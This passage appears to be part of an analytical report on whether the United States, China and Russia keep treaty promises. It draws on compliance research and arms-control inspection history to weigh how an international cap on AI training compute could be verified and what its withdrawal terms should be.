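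Jones and Hameiri add that some Chinese breaches happen without an order from the central government. In 1999 the central government adopted a policy of "zero growth" in fishing, but coastal provinces subsidised bigger trawlers and tolerated illegal boats. The government gave up the policy around 2010, and by 2015 China had the world's largest fishing fleet. A province that had invested heavily in data centres might have similar reasons to overlook a cap on AI training. But the leadership would probably watch a few frontier laboratories more closely than thousands of trawlers.

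### Chinese doubts about American promises

Chinese experts question whether Washington would keep its commitments, much as American sceptics question whether Beijing would. In May 2026 Geopolitechs' *Is Mythos Restarting U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue?*, whose author has taken part in unofficial talks between the two countries, described many Chinese observers as "deeply skeptical about the durability of U.S. political commitments". They fear that Congress or a change in American politics could undo even a deal that the president sincerely wanted. Some also fear that a later administration would use the arrangements China had accepted as evidence that China was not complying.

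Other Chinese experts worry more about who writes the rules. AI Safety in China's *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* quotes Cai Cuihong of Fudan University, who says China would not accept "compliance frameworks defined unilaterally by the US". Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University considers a sweeping framework unrealistic and prefers narrow technical exchanges. A change in American policy would also do less damage to a narrow exchange.

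The midterm elections of November 2026 made the doubts about durability more pressing. Democrats won both chambers of Congress, with at least 256 seats in the House and 55 in the Senate, according to The Business Times' *Trump, weakened by midterms, needs a win when he meets Xi* (2026). The article reported that Chinese analysts were already asking what Trump could deliver without Congress, and that officials in Beijing knew his successor could be tougher. Later that month, CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) listed new American curbs on AI chips and the political shift in Washington among the threats to the détente.

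A treaty on AI would need 67 votes if every senator voted, so even if all the Democrats supported it, at least 12 Republicans would have to join them. The Democrats are also unlikely to be united. When plans for the AI dialogue emerged, the Democratic senator Richard Blumenthal told Semafor that he was not sure China was "a trustworthy partner".

Trump could avoid the Senate vote by making a political commitment or an executive agreement, the other form of agreement described in *International Law and Agreements* (Mulligan, 2023). But he would still need Congress for much of the substance. The technology analyst Paul Triolo told VOA (*US, China plan AI incident channel*) that both countries would first need domestic systems requiring major AI companies to report serious incidents. A nationwide reporting requirement in the United States would probably take an act of Congress.

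These doubts complicate the argument that domestic restraints make promises credible. England's Parliament wanted the Crown to pay its debts, but a Congress that distrusts China could be the institution that breaks an AI agreement. Domestic restraints protect whatever is already law, so a hostile president would find it harder to leave an agreement that Congress had written into a statute. The Iran deal had no such protection, and Trump ended American participation while international inspectors were still reporting that Iran was keeping to the deal's main limits.

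American courts do restrain presidents in their dealings with China. In February 2026 the Supreme Court ruled that an emergency law did not authorise Trump's tariffs, and new tariffs now require slower investigations, according to The Business Times. A Chinese court would be very unlikely to take a similar power from Xi during a trade dispute. The claim that all great powers are alike is therefore wrong about domestic politics, though it is often right about how they treat international rulings.

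### Open withdrawal and secret breach

Defenders of the distinction between the two kinds of state reply that leaving a treaty openly does less damage than cheating on it. A state that gives the required notice and respects the treaty until the notice expires has never broken it, and its partner has time to prepare. The United States gave Russia six months' notice before leaving the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, whereas the Soviet Union gave other states no warning of its biological weapons programme.

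A hypothetical example shows how much this could matter for AI. If inspectors had a 20 per cent chance each year of discovering a hidden programme of oversized training runs, the cheater would have an advantage for five years on average before being caught. A state that announced its withdrawal would get no head start if its rival could resume training before the notice period ended. Inspectors and a free press do more to prevent hidden cheating than to prevent open withdrawal, so the reply supports the sceptics' concern about closed political systems.

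The reply covers only part of the American record. Shultz tried to avoid giving the six months' notice that the United States had promised, Washington left the Iran deal without notice, and White House officials hid their support for the contras. The reply also partly favours Russia, because Moscow announced its suspension of New START and the United States could respond. Even a lawful exit can make an agreement almost worthless to a partner that has made hard-to-reverse changes in the expectation that it would last. If China had dismantled a training programme in return for an American promise, six months' notice might not give it enough time to rebuild.

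### Exit clauses for an AI agreement

Finke examined how a future agreement might handle withdrawal. Finke assumes that China and the NATO states have capped the computation used for training, that some states outside the agreement could still develop frontier AI, and that no member can remotely switch off another's chips. Members would then comply mainly to protect their reputations. Finke surveyed earlier treaties on weapons and the environment and found that none specified when its purpose would be fulfilled and it should end. Most of their exit provisions cover members that want to leave before then.

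Finke recommends an initial term of five years, during which a new organisation would propose conditions for raising the cap. If the members could not agree on them, they could extend the agreement for two years or end it. Any member could also withdraw on four months' notice because of extraordinary events.

The four-month notice period is based on the time it takes to build a data centre. Finke imagines an outside state acquiring enough chips for a training run at the permitted limit and starting to build. The fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about four months, so members would have time to leave the agreement and stay ahead. The notice period would be shorter than those in about 70% of the 86 international agreements in an earlier study that Finke cites.

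Four months' notice might be too short for a member responding to another member's withdrawal. A country with plenty of suitable chips already running AI services could switch some of them to training when the notice expired. A country that needed a new gigawatt-scale data centre would have to wait about a year, even on the fastest schedule Finke found, so it would be behind for the first eight months after the exit. At present this would probably favour the United States, so China might ask for longer notice. But a longer period would give an outside state more time to catch up while the members remained bound.

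Inspections should continue until the last day of the notice period, and members could agree to an extra inspection as soon as a state gives notice. Otherwise a departing state could use the four months to start the forbidden run. Neither measure would stop a government from secretly preparing before it gave notice.

"Extraordinary events" is a vague condition for leaving a treaty. Finke rates it low on verifiability and on how accurately it tracks whether the danger from AI has passed, but high on preserving sovereignty. Several arms treaties use the phrase and let each member judge whether such events have occurred. President Bush cited terrorists and "rogue states" when he withdrew the United States from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty. North Korea used a similar clause to leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003, and many members still do not recognise its departure. An AI agreement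 could instead list the events that justify leaving, such as an outside state assembling a stated number of chips, and require the departing member to show its evidence. However, a short list might omit a danger that would justify leaving.

Finke would leave out the withdrawal clause if no outside state could realistically catch up. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a treaty without such a clause normally allows withdrawal only if the parties intended to permit it or the treaty's nature implies it. Omitting the clause would make promises look firmer, but China's treatment of the Hong Kong agreement suggests that a determined government may disregard a treaty it cannot leave. On sovereignty, Finke similarly argues that members with too little freedom to change course are more likely to violate the agreement.

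Under a fixed term, companies that expect the cap to expire can spend the final year preparing enormous training runs. The term could also extend into another presidency. A five-year agreement that took effect in 2027 would outlast Trump's term by about three years, and his successor could give four months' notice of withdrawal on the first day in office. Congress could partly address China's concern by requiring congressional consent for withdrawal, as it did for NATO, although a later Congress could repeal that requirement.

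## Whether domestic rule of law or legal tradition predicts compliance

The United States, Russia and China differ in too many ways besides the rule of law for their records to show whether it makes a government more reliable. Political scientists have therefore compared many countries to see whether states with strong courts, elected governments or a particular legal tradition keep more of their treaty promises. None of these comparisons concerns AI, and few concern weapons.

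### Rule of law and currency restrictions

The clearest evidence that the domestic rule of law predicts compliance comes from international monetary law. Simmons (2000), in *International Law and State Behavior*, studied Article VIII of the International Monetary Fund's founding agreement. A state that accepts this article promises not to restrict current payments abroad, so an importer who owes dollars to a foreign supplier can obtain them. Acceptance is voluntary but permanent. Governments are most tempted to break the promise when foreign currency runs short.

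The sample consisted of 691 observations, each covering one country in one year between 1982 and 1995. All the countries had accepted the obligation, and Simmons counted any restriction as a breach. Moving from a low score for the rule of law to a high one (from 2.3 to 5.7 on a six-point scale) cut the probability of a breach by 45 percentage points. Democracy made almost no difference after Simmons controlled for other factors. A comparable rise in breaches within a country's region had a larger effect than the rule of law, raising the probability by 62 points. Countries with competent bureaucracies committed breaches more often, presumably because rationing foreign currency takes administrative skill.

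The scale came from a firm that advises investors on political risk. Countries scored high if they had strong courts, orderly transfers of power and citizens who settled disputes through established institutions. The scale did not directly measure whether a court could overrule the government, so a policy-first state with predictable commercial courts might score well.

Simmons also attributes the result to reputation in markets, whereas the credible-commitment argument relies on domestic courts and legislatures. The IMF rarely punished governments, but investors and traders could take their business elsewhere. A government known for respecting property therefore had more reputation to lose by breaking its word than an erratic one did. A hidden AI training run would not cause this market reaction, and investors who learned of it might even approve.

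Some countries did not fit the average pattern. By 1997, 38 members had never broken the rule, including the United States and Germany but also Russia, Saudi Arabia and Yemen. China, Poland and India were among the countries that had restrictions soon after accepting the obligation. Russia and China had accepted it only in 1996, so their records were very short. Britain, France and Japan had imposed restrictions at some point since 1967. Simmons did not check whether the IMF's board had temporarily approved a restriction, which would have made it lawful.

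### How selection can imitate a treaty's effect

Simmons also asked whether accepting Article VIII changed government behaviour. For countries in similar economic conditions, the estimated probability of restrictions was 87 per cent without the commitment and 69 per cent with it. The difference reached 27 percentage points two years after a country had lifted its last restrictions and practically disappeared after six years.

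A selection effect can produce a difference between members and non-members even when a treaty changes nothing. Imagine 200 states and a treaty that requires its members to report large AI training runs. Half the states are willing to report, and 90 per cent of them do so whether or not they join. The other half are unwilling, and 30 per cent of them report whether or not they join. Willing states are more likely to join, so members report at a higher rate than non-members.

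| States | Members | Members that report | Non-members | Non-members that report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Willing | 80 | 72 | 20 | 18 |
| Unwilling | 20 | 6 | 80 | 24 |
| All | 100 | 78 | 100 | 42 |

The reporting rate is 36 percentage points higher among members than among non-members, even though the treaty has had no effect. A researcher who knew which states were willing could compare willing members with willing non-members, and would find that 90 per cent of each group reported. But researchers usually cannot observe willingness directly. The same problem can make the rule of law appear to matter more than it does. If countries with strong courts also tend to have companies that already publish a great deal, those countries will report more often even if their courts contribute nothing.

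Von Stein (2005), in *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?*, argued that selection explained much of the apparent effect of the IMF's Article VIII. The data covered up to 133 IMF members from 1967 to 1997. Countries that had accepted the article restricted payments in 26 per cent of the years observed, compared with 76 per cent for countries that had not. But much of the change came before acceptance. Among countries that later accepted the article, the share with restrictions fell from 70 to 31 per cent, beginning about four years before they accepted. The IMF usually urged countries to remove their restrictions before making the legal commitment.

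Some reasons for joining a treaty, such as a government's commitment to liberal economic policy, are hard to measure. Von Stein used a statistical model that tries to account for them and concluded that the legal commitment itself had little constraining power. Simmons and Hopkins (2005), in *The Constraining Power of International Treaties*, put the model's estimate of the effect at 13 points, compared with the original 27.

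Simmons and Hopkins replied that a treaty can attract willing states and also restrain them afterwards. A government that removes restrictions so that it can join may already be changing its conduct because of the treaty. They traced most of the gap between the two estimates to technical choices, especially how each model accounted for the time since a country's last restriction. They then matched countries that joined with non-members that had similar incomes, reserves, trade policies and past restrictions. The commitment reduced the probability of restrictions by 24.2 percentage points in the year after joining.

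The 95 per cent confidence interval for that estimate runs from 3.9 to 43.1 points, so the commitment may have had a very small effect or a large one. Simmons and Hopkins found suitable matches for only 42 to 47 of the 66 joining countries they examined, and matching cannot control for unmeasured causes. An AI treaty would be much harder to study this way, because only a handful of states have companies that train frontier models.

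This dispute is about the effect of joining, so it does not overturn the finding on the rule of law, which compares members with one another. Selection could still distort that finding. The comparison would understate the importance of the rule of law if countries with weak legal institutions joined only when their governments were unusually determined to comply, and overstate it if the IMF persuaded some of them to join before they were ready.

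### Keeping a promise under American pressure

Investors had much less influence over a dispute about the International Criminal Court, which tries people for genocide, war crimes and other grave offences. Between 2002 and 2006 the United States pressed other countries to sign agreements not to surrender Americans to the court, and threatened to withdraw military aid from those that refused. Members of the court had already promised to cooperate with it. In *Who Keeps International Commitments and Why?*, Kelley (2007) asked why some governments signed and others did not.

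In a 2010 review of compliance research, Simmons reports Kelley's finding that International Criminal Court members with a strong rule of law were especially likely to refuse to sign agreements with the United States not to surrender its nationals to the court. Costa Rica, Estonia and Australia refused, citing their earlier legal obligations as the main reason. Botswana, another member, signed. Kelley's result suggests that a legal commitment can influence a government even when keeping it brings no obvious material reward.

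However, the countries that joined the court often supported its aims, so they had a reason to refuse besides respect for law. The threatened penalties varied, since American law exempted NATO members and several other allies, including Australia, from the loss of military aid. Washington also argued that the court's statute allowed such agreements, so it was disputed whether signing one was a breach. An AI limit would be a harder test, because a government that respected a cap on training might let a rival take a military lead, which is a greater risk than losing some aid.

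### Elected governments and alliances

Alliance treaties have stakes closer to those of an AI treaty, because keeping an alliance commitment can mean going to war. Older research suggested that allies joined one another's wars only about 25 per cent of the time. *Reevaluating Alliance Reliability* (2000) questioned this figure because many alliance treaties promise help only in specified circumstances. If a treaty covers only an attack by one named country, a government that stays out of its ally's war with a different country hasn't broken the treaty. *Alliance Reliability in Times of War* (2003), by Brett Ashley Leeds, found that states kept their alliance commitments about 75 per cent of the time.

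Leeds also found that democracies broke fewer of these promises than other states, and that great powers broke more. The United States, China and Russia are all great powers, so the second finding is a reason for caution about all three. Gartzke and Gleditsch (2004), however, found democracies less likely to help an ally at war. The two results depend on different data and different choices about which wars to count.

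Changes inside a country may matter more than its type of government. *Interests, Institutions, and the Reliability of International Commitments* (Leeds, Mattes and Vogel, 2009) found that when a new leader drew support from different groups in society than the previous leader had, non-democracies became more likely to violate their alliances but democracies did not. This would make China fairly predictable while the Communist Party's base of support remained stable, and less predictable after an upheaval. It would also suggest that a normal change of party in Washington should do little harm to American compliance. The American withdrawals from the Iran deal and the Paris Agreement fit that prediction badly, although neither agreement was an alliance.

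Leeds and Savun, whose work Simmons reviews, found that about 34 per cent of alliances over two centuries ended in opportunistic violation. The risk more than doubled after a large change in a member's power or political institutions, or after a member formed a new outside alliance. Rapid progress in AI could cause such a change in power within a few years. But a breach of an alliance is much easier to detect than a secret training run, because an ally quickly knows whether the promised troops have arrived.

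### Legal tradition, joining and suing

Research on legal tradition is mostly about which treaties and courts states join. Legal tradition could plausibly affect that decision. A treaty is a formal written text, so it fits easily into a civil-law system. Governments in common-law countries may hesitate to ratify a treaty because independent judges may give it consequences the government did not expect.

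Legal tradition is only weakly related to the ratification of arms control treaties. Between 1975 and 2016, across 171 countries, civil-law states had ratified an average of about 7.1 of nineteen arms control treaties and protocols, compared with 6.3 for common-law states. With controls for political, economic and security conditions, a simple division into civil and common law shows no significant difference. Civil-law countries ratify about 9 per cent more only when Islamic and mixed systems form separate groups, and even then the difference is significant only at a lenient threshold. The gap is also weaker among autocracies than among democracies.

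The prediction for Russia depends on how its legal system is classified. It should ratify relatively many treaties if classed as French-origin civil law, but relatively few if classed as socialist, since socialist systems ratify fewer than even common-law ones. The totals also give a ban on blinding lasers the same weight as the Non-Proliferation Treaty. More importantly, they measure only ratification, which doesn't guarantee compliance. The Soviet Union made biological weapons after ratifying the ban on them.

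Legal tradition also helps explain which states joined the International Criminal Court. *The Creation and Expansion of the International Criminal Court* (Powell and Mitchell, 2008) examines signatures and ratifications from 1998 to 2004 and finds that civil-law and common-law states joined more readily than states with Islamic or mixed systems. Powell and Mitchell attribute this to the court's procedures, which combine features of civil and common law and so were familiar to lawyers from both traditions. Yet the United States, a common-law country whose officials took a large part in the negotiations, reportedly voted against the court's statute, as did China, which Powell and Mitchell classify as mixed.

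Governments may also join the same institution for opposite reasons. Powell and Mitchell describe research by Danner and Simmons that found that peaceful democracies and non-democracies with recent civil conflict were almost equally likely to ratify. The peaceful democracies expected few prosecutions of their own citizens. The non-democracies may have wanted to convince others that they would behave better in future. A treaty partner could therefore infer little about how either would behave from the fact that both had ratified.

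Lawsuits are a similarly poor measure of compliance. The United States has brought more cases at the World Trade Organization than any other member, but it is also the most frequent defendant. A government can sue to make others follow rules that it breaks itself. Simmons cites an estimate that losing governments comply with WTO panel rulings about 90 per cent of the time, but this excludes disputes that never reached a ruling. Since December 2019 the WTO's appeals body has been unable to hear cases because the United States blocked the appointment of its judges. Unlike the United States, China joined an alternative appeals arrangement.

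Similarity between two legal systems may matter more to an American-Chinese agreement than either system alone. States with similar legal systems are more likely to form alliances with each other, perhaps because their negotiators attach the same meanings to legal terms. Preliminary evidence suggests they also break fewer alliance promises to each other. The United States and China lack this advantage, but their negotiators could partly compensate by defining important terms in detail and testing the definitions on worked examples before signing.

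### Which treaties have changed conduct

A country's rule of law may make little difference to compliance in fields where treaties rarely change anyone's conduct. The broadest evidence on whether treaties change conduct comes from *International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects*, a 2022 synthesis in the journal PNAS by Steven Hoffman and colleagues. They reviewed 224 studies and then statistically analyzed 82 of higher quality. Trade and finance treaties consistently produced their intended effects, but treaties on security, human rights, the environment and other subjects mostly did not.

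The best evidence that the rule of law predicts compliance, Simmons's research on the IMF, comes from a field in which treaties work unusually well. Companies that trade across borders quickly notice a new restriction and can respond to it. Security treaties have no comparable group of outsiders who can both detect a breach and punish it.

Hoffman and colleagues also found that enforcement mechanisms were the only design choice that might make treaties outside trade and finance more effective. This supports the rationalist view that hard-to-keep commitments need penalties. But adding penalties to a weak treaty may not help, because governments may accept enforcement mainly when they already intend to comply. The synthesis also measured whether treaties achieved their aims rather than whether states complied with them.

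Ratifying treaties on the laws of war may matter little when a government thinks its survival is at stake. Simmons describes work by Valentino and co-authors on 148 international conflicts between 1900 and 2003. States that had ratified the relevant treaties intentionally killed civilians at about the same rate as states that had not. The rate depended on the military strategy states chose. Simmons points out that the treaties could still have had an indirect effect if they discouraged governments from choosing strategies such as starving a besieged city.

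James Morrow, whose research Simmons also reviews, found such an indirect effect through retaliation. Ratification alone did not improve conduct in war, but when both sides had ratified a treaty, each was more likely to answer the other's violations in kind. Retaliation would work for an AI treaty only if each side could see what the other was doing. Morrow found that compliance was particularly poor on the treatment of civilians, where individual soldiers can commit crimes their government has forbidden. AI companies could similarly break a limit that their government wanted to keep.

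### China's record and Chinese public opinion

Human rights treaties seem to have done little to change governments that face few challenges at home. *Do Human Rights Treaties Make a Difference?* (Hathaway, 2002) found that countries that had ratified such treaties did not consistently behave better than others, and sometimes behaved worse. *Mobilizing for Human Rights* (Simmons, 2009) found that the treaties helped most in countries that were neither stable democracies nor stable autocracies, where citizens had reasons to invoke a treaty and some freedom to do so. China is a stable autocracy, so this research gives little reason to expect that a treaty by itself would change its conduct.

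China has been selective about outside scrutiny. It ratified the Convention against Torture in 1988 but refused the procedure that allows the treaty's expert committee to investigate evidence of systematic torture. The United States accepted that procedure when it joined in 1994, though both countries refused to let the International Court of Justice settle disputes under the convention. China also signed the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights in 1998 but has never ratified it. For AI treaties, China's refusal of the investigation procedure matters more than a general human rights score, because a verification commitment would require it to accept something similar.

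The G20, a group of major economies, provides evidence on political commitments. The G20 Research Group at the University of Toronto selects promises from each summit and scores every member +1, 0 or −1 for carrying them out. China has generally scored near or somewhat below the G20 average. The scores rely heavily on public announcements, so a government can earn credit by starting a programme that achieves little. They are some evidence that China acts on promises that suit its policies, but almost no evidence of whether it would accept a burdensome limit on its military power.

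Survey experiments test whether Chinese citizens would punish a leader who broke his word. Researchers randomly assign respondents to read different versions of a story and compare their reactions. This removes the selection problem, although the stories are usually imaginary. Weiss and Dafoe (2019), in *Authoritarian Audiences, Rhetoric, and Propaganda in International Crises*, found that Chinese respondents disapproved more of inaction after their government had explicitly threatened to use force. But respondents approved of vague tough talk even when the government then did nothing.

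Li and Chen (2021) found similar disapproval, of both broken commitments and empty threats, in *Public Opinion, International Reputation, and Audience Costs in an Authoritarian Regime*. Concern about China's international reputation appeared to be an important reason. In *Can China Back Down?* (2018), Quek and Johnston found that respondents were more tolerant of restraint in a territorial crisis when the Chinese leader invoked the country's peaceful identity or the economic cost of fighting. These experiments suggest that audience costs exist in China, but that the government can reduce them through the way it justifies restraint.

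Most of this evidence concerns leaders who looked weak, but breaking an AI limit might make a leader look strong. Citizens who would criticise their government for failing to defend an island could applaud it for overtaking the United States in AI. Censorship might also keep them from learning of the breach. Disapproval in a survey does not threaten a leader who faces no competitive election, though it may worry one who fears protests or rivals within the party.

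Some of these doubts apply to democracies too. Simmons describes survey experiments by Michael Tomz in which respondents opposed a policy much more often after learning that it violated international law. She warns that such opinions do not easily become electoral pressure. American voters have rarely decided an election on a treaty, and few would hear about a classified military training run before they voted.

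### The data that would settle the question

No existing dataset has everything needed for an ideal comparison. Such a comparison would examine a burdensome security commitment, with the same inspectors applying the same standard to every member. It would measure whether courts and legislatures can actually restrain the government, rather than using democracy or investors' opinions as a proxy, and it would record each state's conduct before it joined.

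Even with good data, researchers would struggle to detect differences in compliance among the great powers. Suppose that law-bound governments keep 90 per cent of difficult promises and policy-first governments keep 70 per cent. A researcher would need about 62 independent decisions in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting this difference at the usual level of significance. The United States, China and Russia have faced far fewer comparable decisions under demanding arms control treaties. Repeated decisions by one government are also not independent, since the same leader may make all of them for the same reason.

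Researchers could learn more from countries whose courts gained or lost independence while their treaty duties stayed the same. If Hungary or Turkey had become slower to answer inspectors after its government gained influence over the judges, that would be better evidence than a comparison of Hungary with Sweden. Researchers would still have to rule out other causes, because governments that take control of the courts often change their foreign policy too.

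The parties to an AI treaty could produce useful evidence from its first year by recording every deadline, declaration, request for access and reply. Inspectors could also choose some declared data centres at random, so that governments could not steer them towards compliant ones. The results would give a fair estimate of how often each country broke the rules at its declared data centres, but not at undeclared ones.

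## How inspected arms control commitments have been kept

Arms control treaties provide a small amount of evidence about how policy-first governments behave when others can check their promises about weapons. The evidence is biased towards easier promises, because when negotiators could not agree on inspections, they sometimes left the conduct that needed inspecting out of the treaty.

### Three inspections or seven

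In early 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. Seismometers could not always distinguish a small underground explosion from an earthquake, so the United States wanted to send teams to suspicious sites. An article in War on the Rocks recounts that the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev offered three visits a year, while the United States asked for seven.

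Both governments had changed their positions on inspections several times. According to a chronology in TIME, Moscow first proposed three inspections in August 1960, when the Americans suggested 20. It withdrew the offer in November 1961, saying that the West only wanted to send in "NATO spies". The two sides later disagreed about what the Americans had offered. Kennedy wrote to Khrushchev that the American negotiator had mentioned only a number between eight and ten. In April 1963 the State Department told its diplomats in Moscow to deny, if asked, that Washington had ever meant to suggest it would accept two to four, according to the Office of the Historian's *Telegram From the Department of State to the Embassy*. That month the United States and Britain reportedly offered a fixed total of inspections over seven years. *Proposal To Khrushchev On Nuclear Test Ban*, a newspaper report in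 Papers Past, put the total at 30, or slightly more than four a year.

The difference between three and seven inspections a year mattered less than the quality of the seismology. If instruments record 50 unexplained tremors in a year and one is a secret test, three visits to randomly chosen sites have a 6 per cent chance of reaching the right place, and seven have a 14 per cent chance. If better instruments leave only ten tremors unexplained, the chances rise to 30 and 70 per cent. In March 1963 The Harvard Crimson reported the official American view that the Soviet Union could conceal underground tests below five kilotons, but suggested that better detection had made the demand for inspections look unwarranted.

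In July Khrushchev stopped offering inspections but dropped his insistence on a comprehensive ban, according to the Arms Control Association. The treaty reached that month banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. Leaving out underground tests removed the need for the inspections that worried the Kremlin, according to the JFK Library's *Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*.

Both countries then stopped testing in the atmosphere, but together they carried out more than a thousand further tests underground. The treaty also forbade underground explosions that spread radioactive debris beyond the testing country's borders, but debris from a Soviet test in January 1965 reached Japan, and debris from American tests reached Canada. The Soviet Union kept the main promise of 1963, but that does not show whether it would have kept a promise that required inspectors.

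### Missiles destroyed in front of inspectors

Mikhail Gorbachev accepted inspections far more intrusive than those Khrushchev had refused. Under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987, the United States and the Soviet Union promised to destroy all their ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres within three years, and never to make or test such missiles again. Inspectors counted the missiles, watched crews burn, crush or blow them up, and returned to bases at short notice. The United States also stationed inspectors permanently outside a missile factory at Votkinsk in Russia, and the Soviet Union did the same at Magna in Utah.

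Under the INF Treaty, the Soviet Union had eliminated 1,846 missiles and the United States 846 by the end of May 1991. The Soviet government finished its eliminations about seven months before the country dissolved, although Downs and colleagues hesitated to treat the treaty as a demanding agreement because the Soviet political system had since disappeared. That system was already becoming more open, however, and Gorbachev wanted to reduce military spending, so the case does not show what a more hostile Soviet leadership would have done.

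The inspectors saw only what the two governments had declared. In March 1990, four months after the Berlin Wall opened, East Germany disclosed that it had 24 SS-23 missiles, a type that the treaty required the Soviet Union to destroy. Bulgaria and Czechoslovakia had some too. Moscow said that it had transferred the missiles before signing the treaty and no longer owned them. The United States accused Moscow of negotiating in bad faith by not mentioning the transfers. Whether or not the transfers broke the treaty, they came to light through political change in East Germany.

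The Krasnoyarsk radar was easier to find. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty did not provide for site visits, so each side watched the other mainly with satellites and promised not to interfere with the other's. The United States spotted the radar by satellite in 1983, while it was still under construction. It raised the radar in the treaty's consultative commission and later refused to conclude the START treaty on strategic weapons until the Soviet Union dealt with it. In 1987 the Soviet government let American congressmen visit the site. It agreed to dismantle the radar in 1989, shortly before Shevardnadze admitted that it violated the treaty.

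Later Russian accounts suggest that the Soviet leadership chose the site largely because building in the far north, where the treaty would have allowed the radar, was more expensive. Shevardnadze told the Soviet parliament that the new leadership had needed four years to learn the truth about the radar. That may have been partly an excuse, but Soviet diplomats may also have been defending the radar without knowing the facts.

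The Soviet Union made a similar charge against the United States, which was installing large new radars at existing early-warning sites in Greenland and Britain. The treaty required the United States to place such radars on the edge of its own territory, and neither site was there. The United States said it was modernising older radars that the treaty did not restrict, though some American arms control experts thought the work was a violation. The United States never conceded that it had broken the treaty, and it kept the radars.

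### The 9M729 and New START

The INF inspections ended in 2001, as the treaty provided, but the ban on missiles continued. The United States later concluded that Russia had developed a banned cruise missile, the 9M729. The treaty allowed tests of sea- and air-launched missiles from fixed launchers on land. According to American intelligence, Russia first tested the 9M729 over a long distance from a fixed launcher, then over less than 500 kilometres from a mobile one. Each series could look lawful on its own, but together they allowed Russia to develop a mobile missile with a banned range.

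The United States accused Russia of violating the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, privately in 2013 and publicly in 2014, without publishing its intelligence. Russia denied any violation, and later said that the missile in question, the 9M729, had a maximum range of 480 kilometres. In January 2019 it showed the missile's launch container to foreign military officers, but American officials stayed away because a container could not show how far the missile could fly. The United States left the treaty that August. In October 2025 Ukrainian officials said that a 9M729 fired at their country had flown more than 1,200 kilometres. If they were right, the American accusation was probably correct, although Russia could have modified the missile after the treaty ended.

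Russia in turn objected to American missile defence sites in Romania and Poland. The sites use a version of a naval launcher that can fire Tomahawk cruise missiles from ships, so Russia argued that the treaty banned it on land. The United States replied that the land version lacked the equipment needed to fire them. Just over two weeks after leaving the treaty, however, the United States tested a cruise missile on land from a launcher of the same family. The test made Russia's complaint harder to dismiss, though it did not prove that the European sites had violated the treaty.

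Russia admitted American inspectors to its missile bases under New START while it was allegedly breaking the INF Treaty. New START, signed in 2010, limited each country to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads and allowed each 18 short-notice inspections a year. At a missile base, the hosts stated how many warheads each missile carried, and the inspectors chose one missile to check. The hosts then exposed that missile's front end, with the warheads covered so that the inspectors could count them without learning their design. The article in War on the Rocks argues that AI monitoring similarly needs to provide evidence of compliance without exposing the secrets around it, but says nobody yet knows whether this would work for frontier computing against a hostile state.

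The United States and Russia both met New START's limits by the February 2018 deadline. They carried out more than 300 inspections, including many after Russia annexed Crimea in 2014. Inspections stopped when the Covid-19 pandemic began in 2020 and never resumed (Ynet, *US claims China conducted secret nuclear weapons test in 2020*, 2026). In August 2022, during the full-scale war in Ukraine, Russia refused an American attempt to restart them, saying that Western sanctions and travel restrictions would prevent its own inspectors from making equivalent visits. The State Department declared Russia in breach of its inspection duties in January 2023, a month before Russia suspended the treaty.

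Moscow said it would still respect the limits on weapons. The State Department found that this was impossible to verify because Russia refused inspections and withheld data, according to Defence Blog's *Russia violates nuclear pact terms*. Washington responded by withholding its own data and refusing Russian inspections. Russia had complained for years that it could not confirm that the United States had permanently converted some submarine launch tubes and B-52 bombers so they could no longer deliver nuclear weapons. The State Department maintained that the conversions met the treaty's requirements.

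A refused inspection is much easier to detect than a hidden missile, so the United States knew immediately that Russia was breaking the verification commitment. But it could not make Russia readmit the inspectors, and from then on it knew less about whether Russia was also exceeding the limits.

### Inspectors in China

China has not joined any treaty that lets foreigners inspect its nuclear arsenal, so its record with inspectors comes mostly from commitments that did not cover its most important weapons.

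The Korean armistice of 1953, which the commander of the Chinese forces in Korea signed, was an early exception. Both sides promised not to bring in additional weapons, and to replace worn-out ones only through named ports monitored by inspectors from Sweden, Switzerland, Poland and Czechoslovakia. The American-led command accused the other side of bringing in aircraft and other arms away from those ports. *Treaty Relations of the People's Republic of China*, a 1967 study by Lee, notes that in 1963 the State Department accused China of four specific treaty violations, two of which concerned the armistice. The American-led command itself expelled the inspectors from the South Korean ports in 1956, renounced the limit on new weapons in 1957 and brought nuclear weapons into South Korea in 1958. Neither side's conduct suggests that inspectors alone can preserve a military limit.

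The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which carries out inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention, has made several hundred visits to China since 1997, most of them to commercial plants. China declared former weapons production facilities, and inspectors verified their destruction. The OPCW has not publicly found China in violation, but it keeps inspection reports confidential, so outsiders cannot judge how well individual visits went. The US State Department says it cannot certify China's full compliance because of Chinese research on toxins and on drugs that could incapacitate people. Routine visits to declared factories might not settle that concern, because such research can take place in a small laboratory elsewhere.

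The United States finished destroying its chemical weapons stockpile in July 2023, eleven years after its extended deadline. Japan has repeatedly missed deadlines for destroying the chemical weapons its army abandoned in China during the Second World War. Both delays were public, and inspectors followed the work. These cases show that a law-bound government can fall years behind on a difficult commitment without hiding it.

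In 1993, before the Chemical Weapons Convention took effect, the United States wrongly accused China of shipping chemical weapons ingredients to Iran aboard a cargo ship, the *Yinhe*. China denied it and, after weeks of argument, agreed to an inspection in Saudi Arabia with American experts present. The inspectors did not find the chemicals. American officials may have believed their intelligence, but the case is a reason for caution about accusations that nobody outside the accusing government can check.

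Safeguards on civil nuclear sites are a weaker test of compliance. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, countries without nuclear weapons must let the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) check all their nuclear material. The five recognised nuclear-weapon states, including China and the United States, have no such duty. Each has voluntarily offered a list of civil facilities, from which the agency chooses a few to inspect. China's agreement took effect in 1989. In 2002, China became the first of the five to bring into force an additional protocol, under which it supplies more information, mainly about its nuclear dealings with other countries. The agency has reported that the material it checked at the selected sites stayed in peaceful use. China could keep its commitment without changing its weapons programme, because it chose which sites to offer.

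The United States offers a broader list of sites for inspection, but also excludes those with direct national security significance. An AI agreement on the same model would let each government choose which data centres inspectors could see, so almost any government could comply with it.

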